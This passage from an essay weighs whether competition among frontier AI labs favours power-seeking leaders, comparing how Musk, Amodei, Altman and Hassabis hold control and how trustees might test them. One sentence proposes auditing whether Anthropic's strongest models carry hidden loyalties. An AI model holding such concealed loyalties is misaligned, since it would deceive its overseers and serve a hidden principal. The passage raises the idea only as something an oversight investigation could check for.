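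That is a good reason, but a leader with something to hide would give it too. METR did keep the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that something is missing. METR's investigation was about the speed of research. Readers would learn much more about Anthropic's leaders from an investigation of whether the company's strongest models had hidden loyalties, and the published report would need to include fewer commercial secrets.

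### What the differences do to the selection claim

So far, the race hasn't eliminated leaders who settled for less than personal control. Musk has that control, but Amodei shares his with six other founders and a trust, Altman has kept his post without voting shares, and Hassabis led DeepMind for twelve years under an owner that had refused to let it leave. None of their companies has dropped out. Insisting on personal control may help a founder, but if survival strongly favoured people who do, the heads of the leading companies should all have it.

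Nobody has managed to remove any of these leaders against their will. Musk's votes protect him, Altman had the support of his staff and investors, and Hassabis was useful to Google. Leaders seem more likely to keep control if they are hard to dismiss, for whatever reason. People who want power have more reason to make themselves hard to dismiss, so they probably have some advantage. But five connected companies and one attempted dismissal are far too few to show how large it is.

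The most informative future event would be Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation telling a chief executive not to build or use a more powerful model while the company was well ahead of its rivals. A leader who defied such an order while behind could plausibly blame the competition, but that excuse would be much weaker with a long lead.

If trustees refused a leader's request, a steward might argue but then comply, while a power-seeker would be more likely to try to replace them. An overconfident steward might also try to replace them, believing they had made a terrible mistake, so the leader's next step would matter. A leader who only thought that these particular trustees were wrong should be willing to submit the decision to other qualified people whom the leader hadn't chosen.
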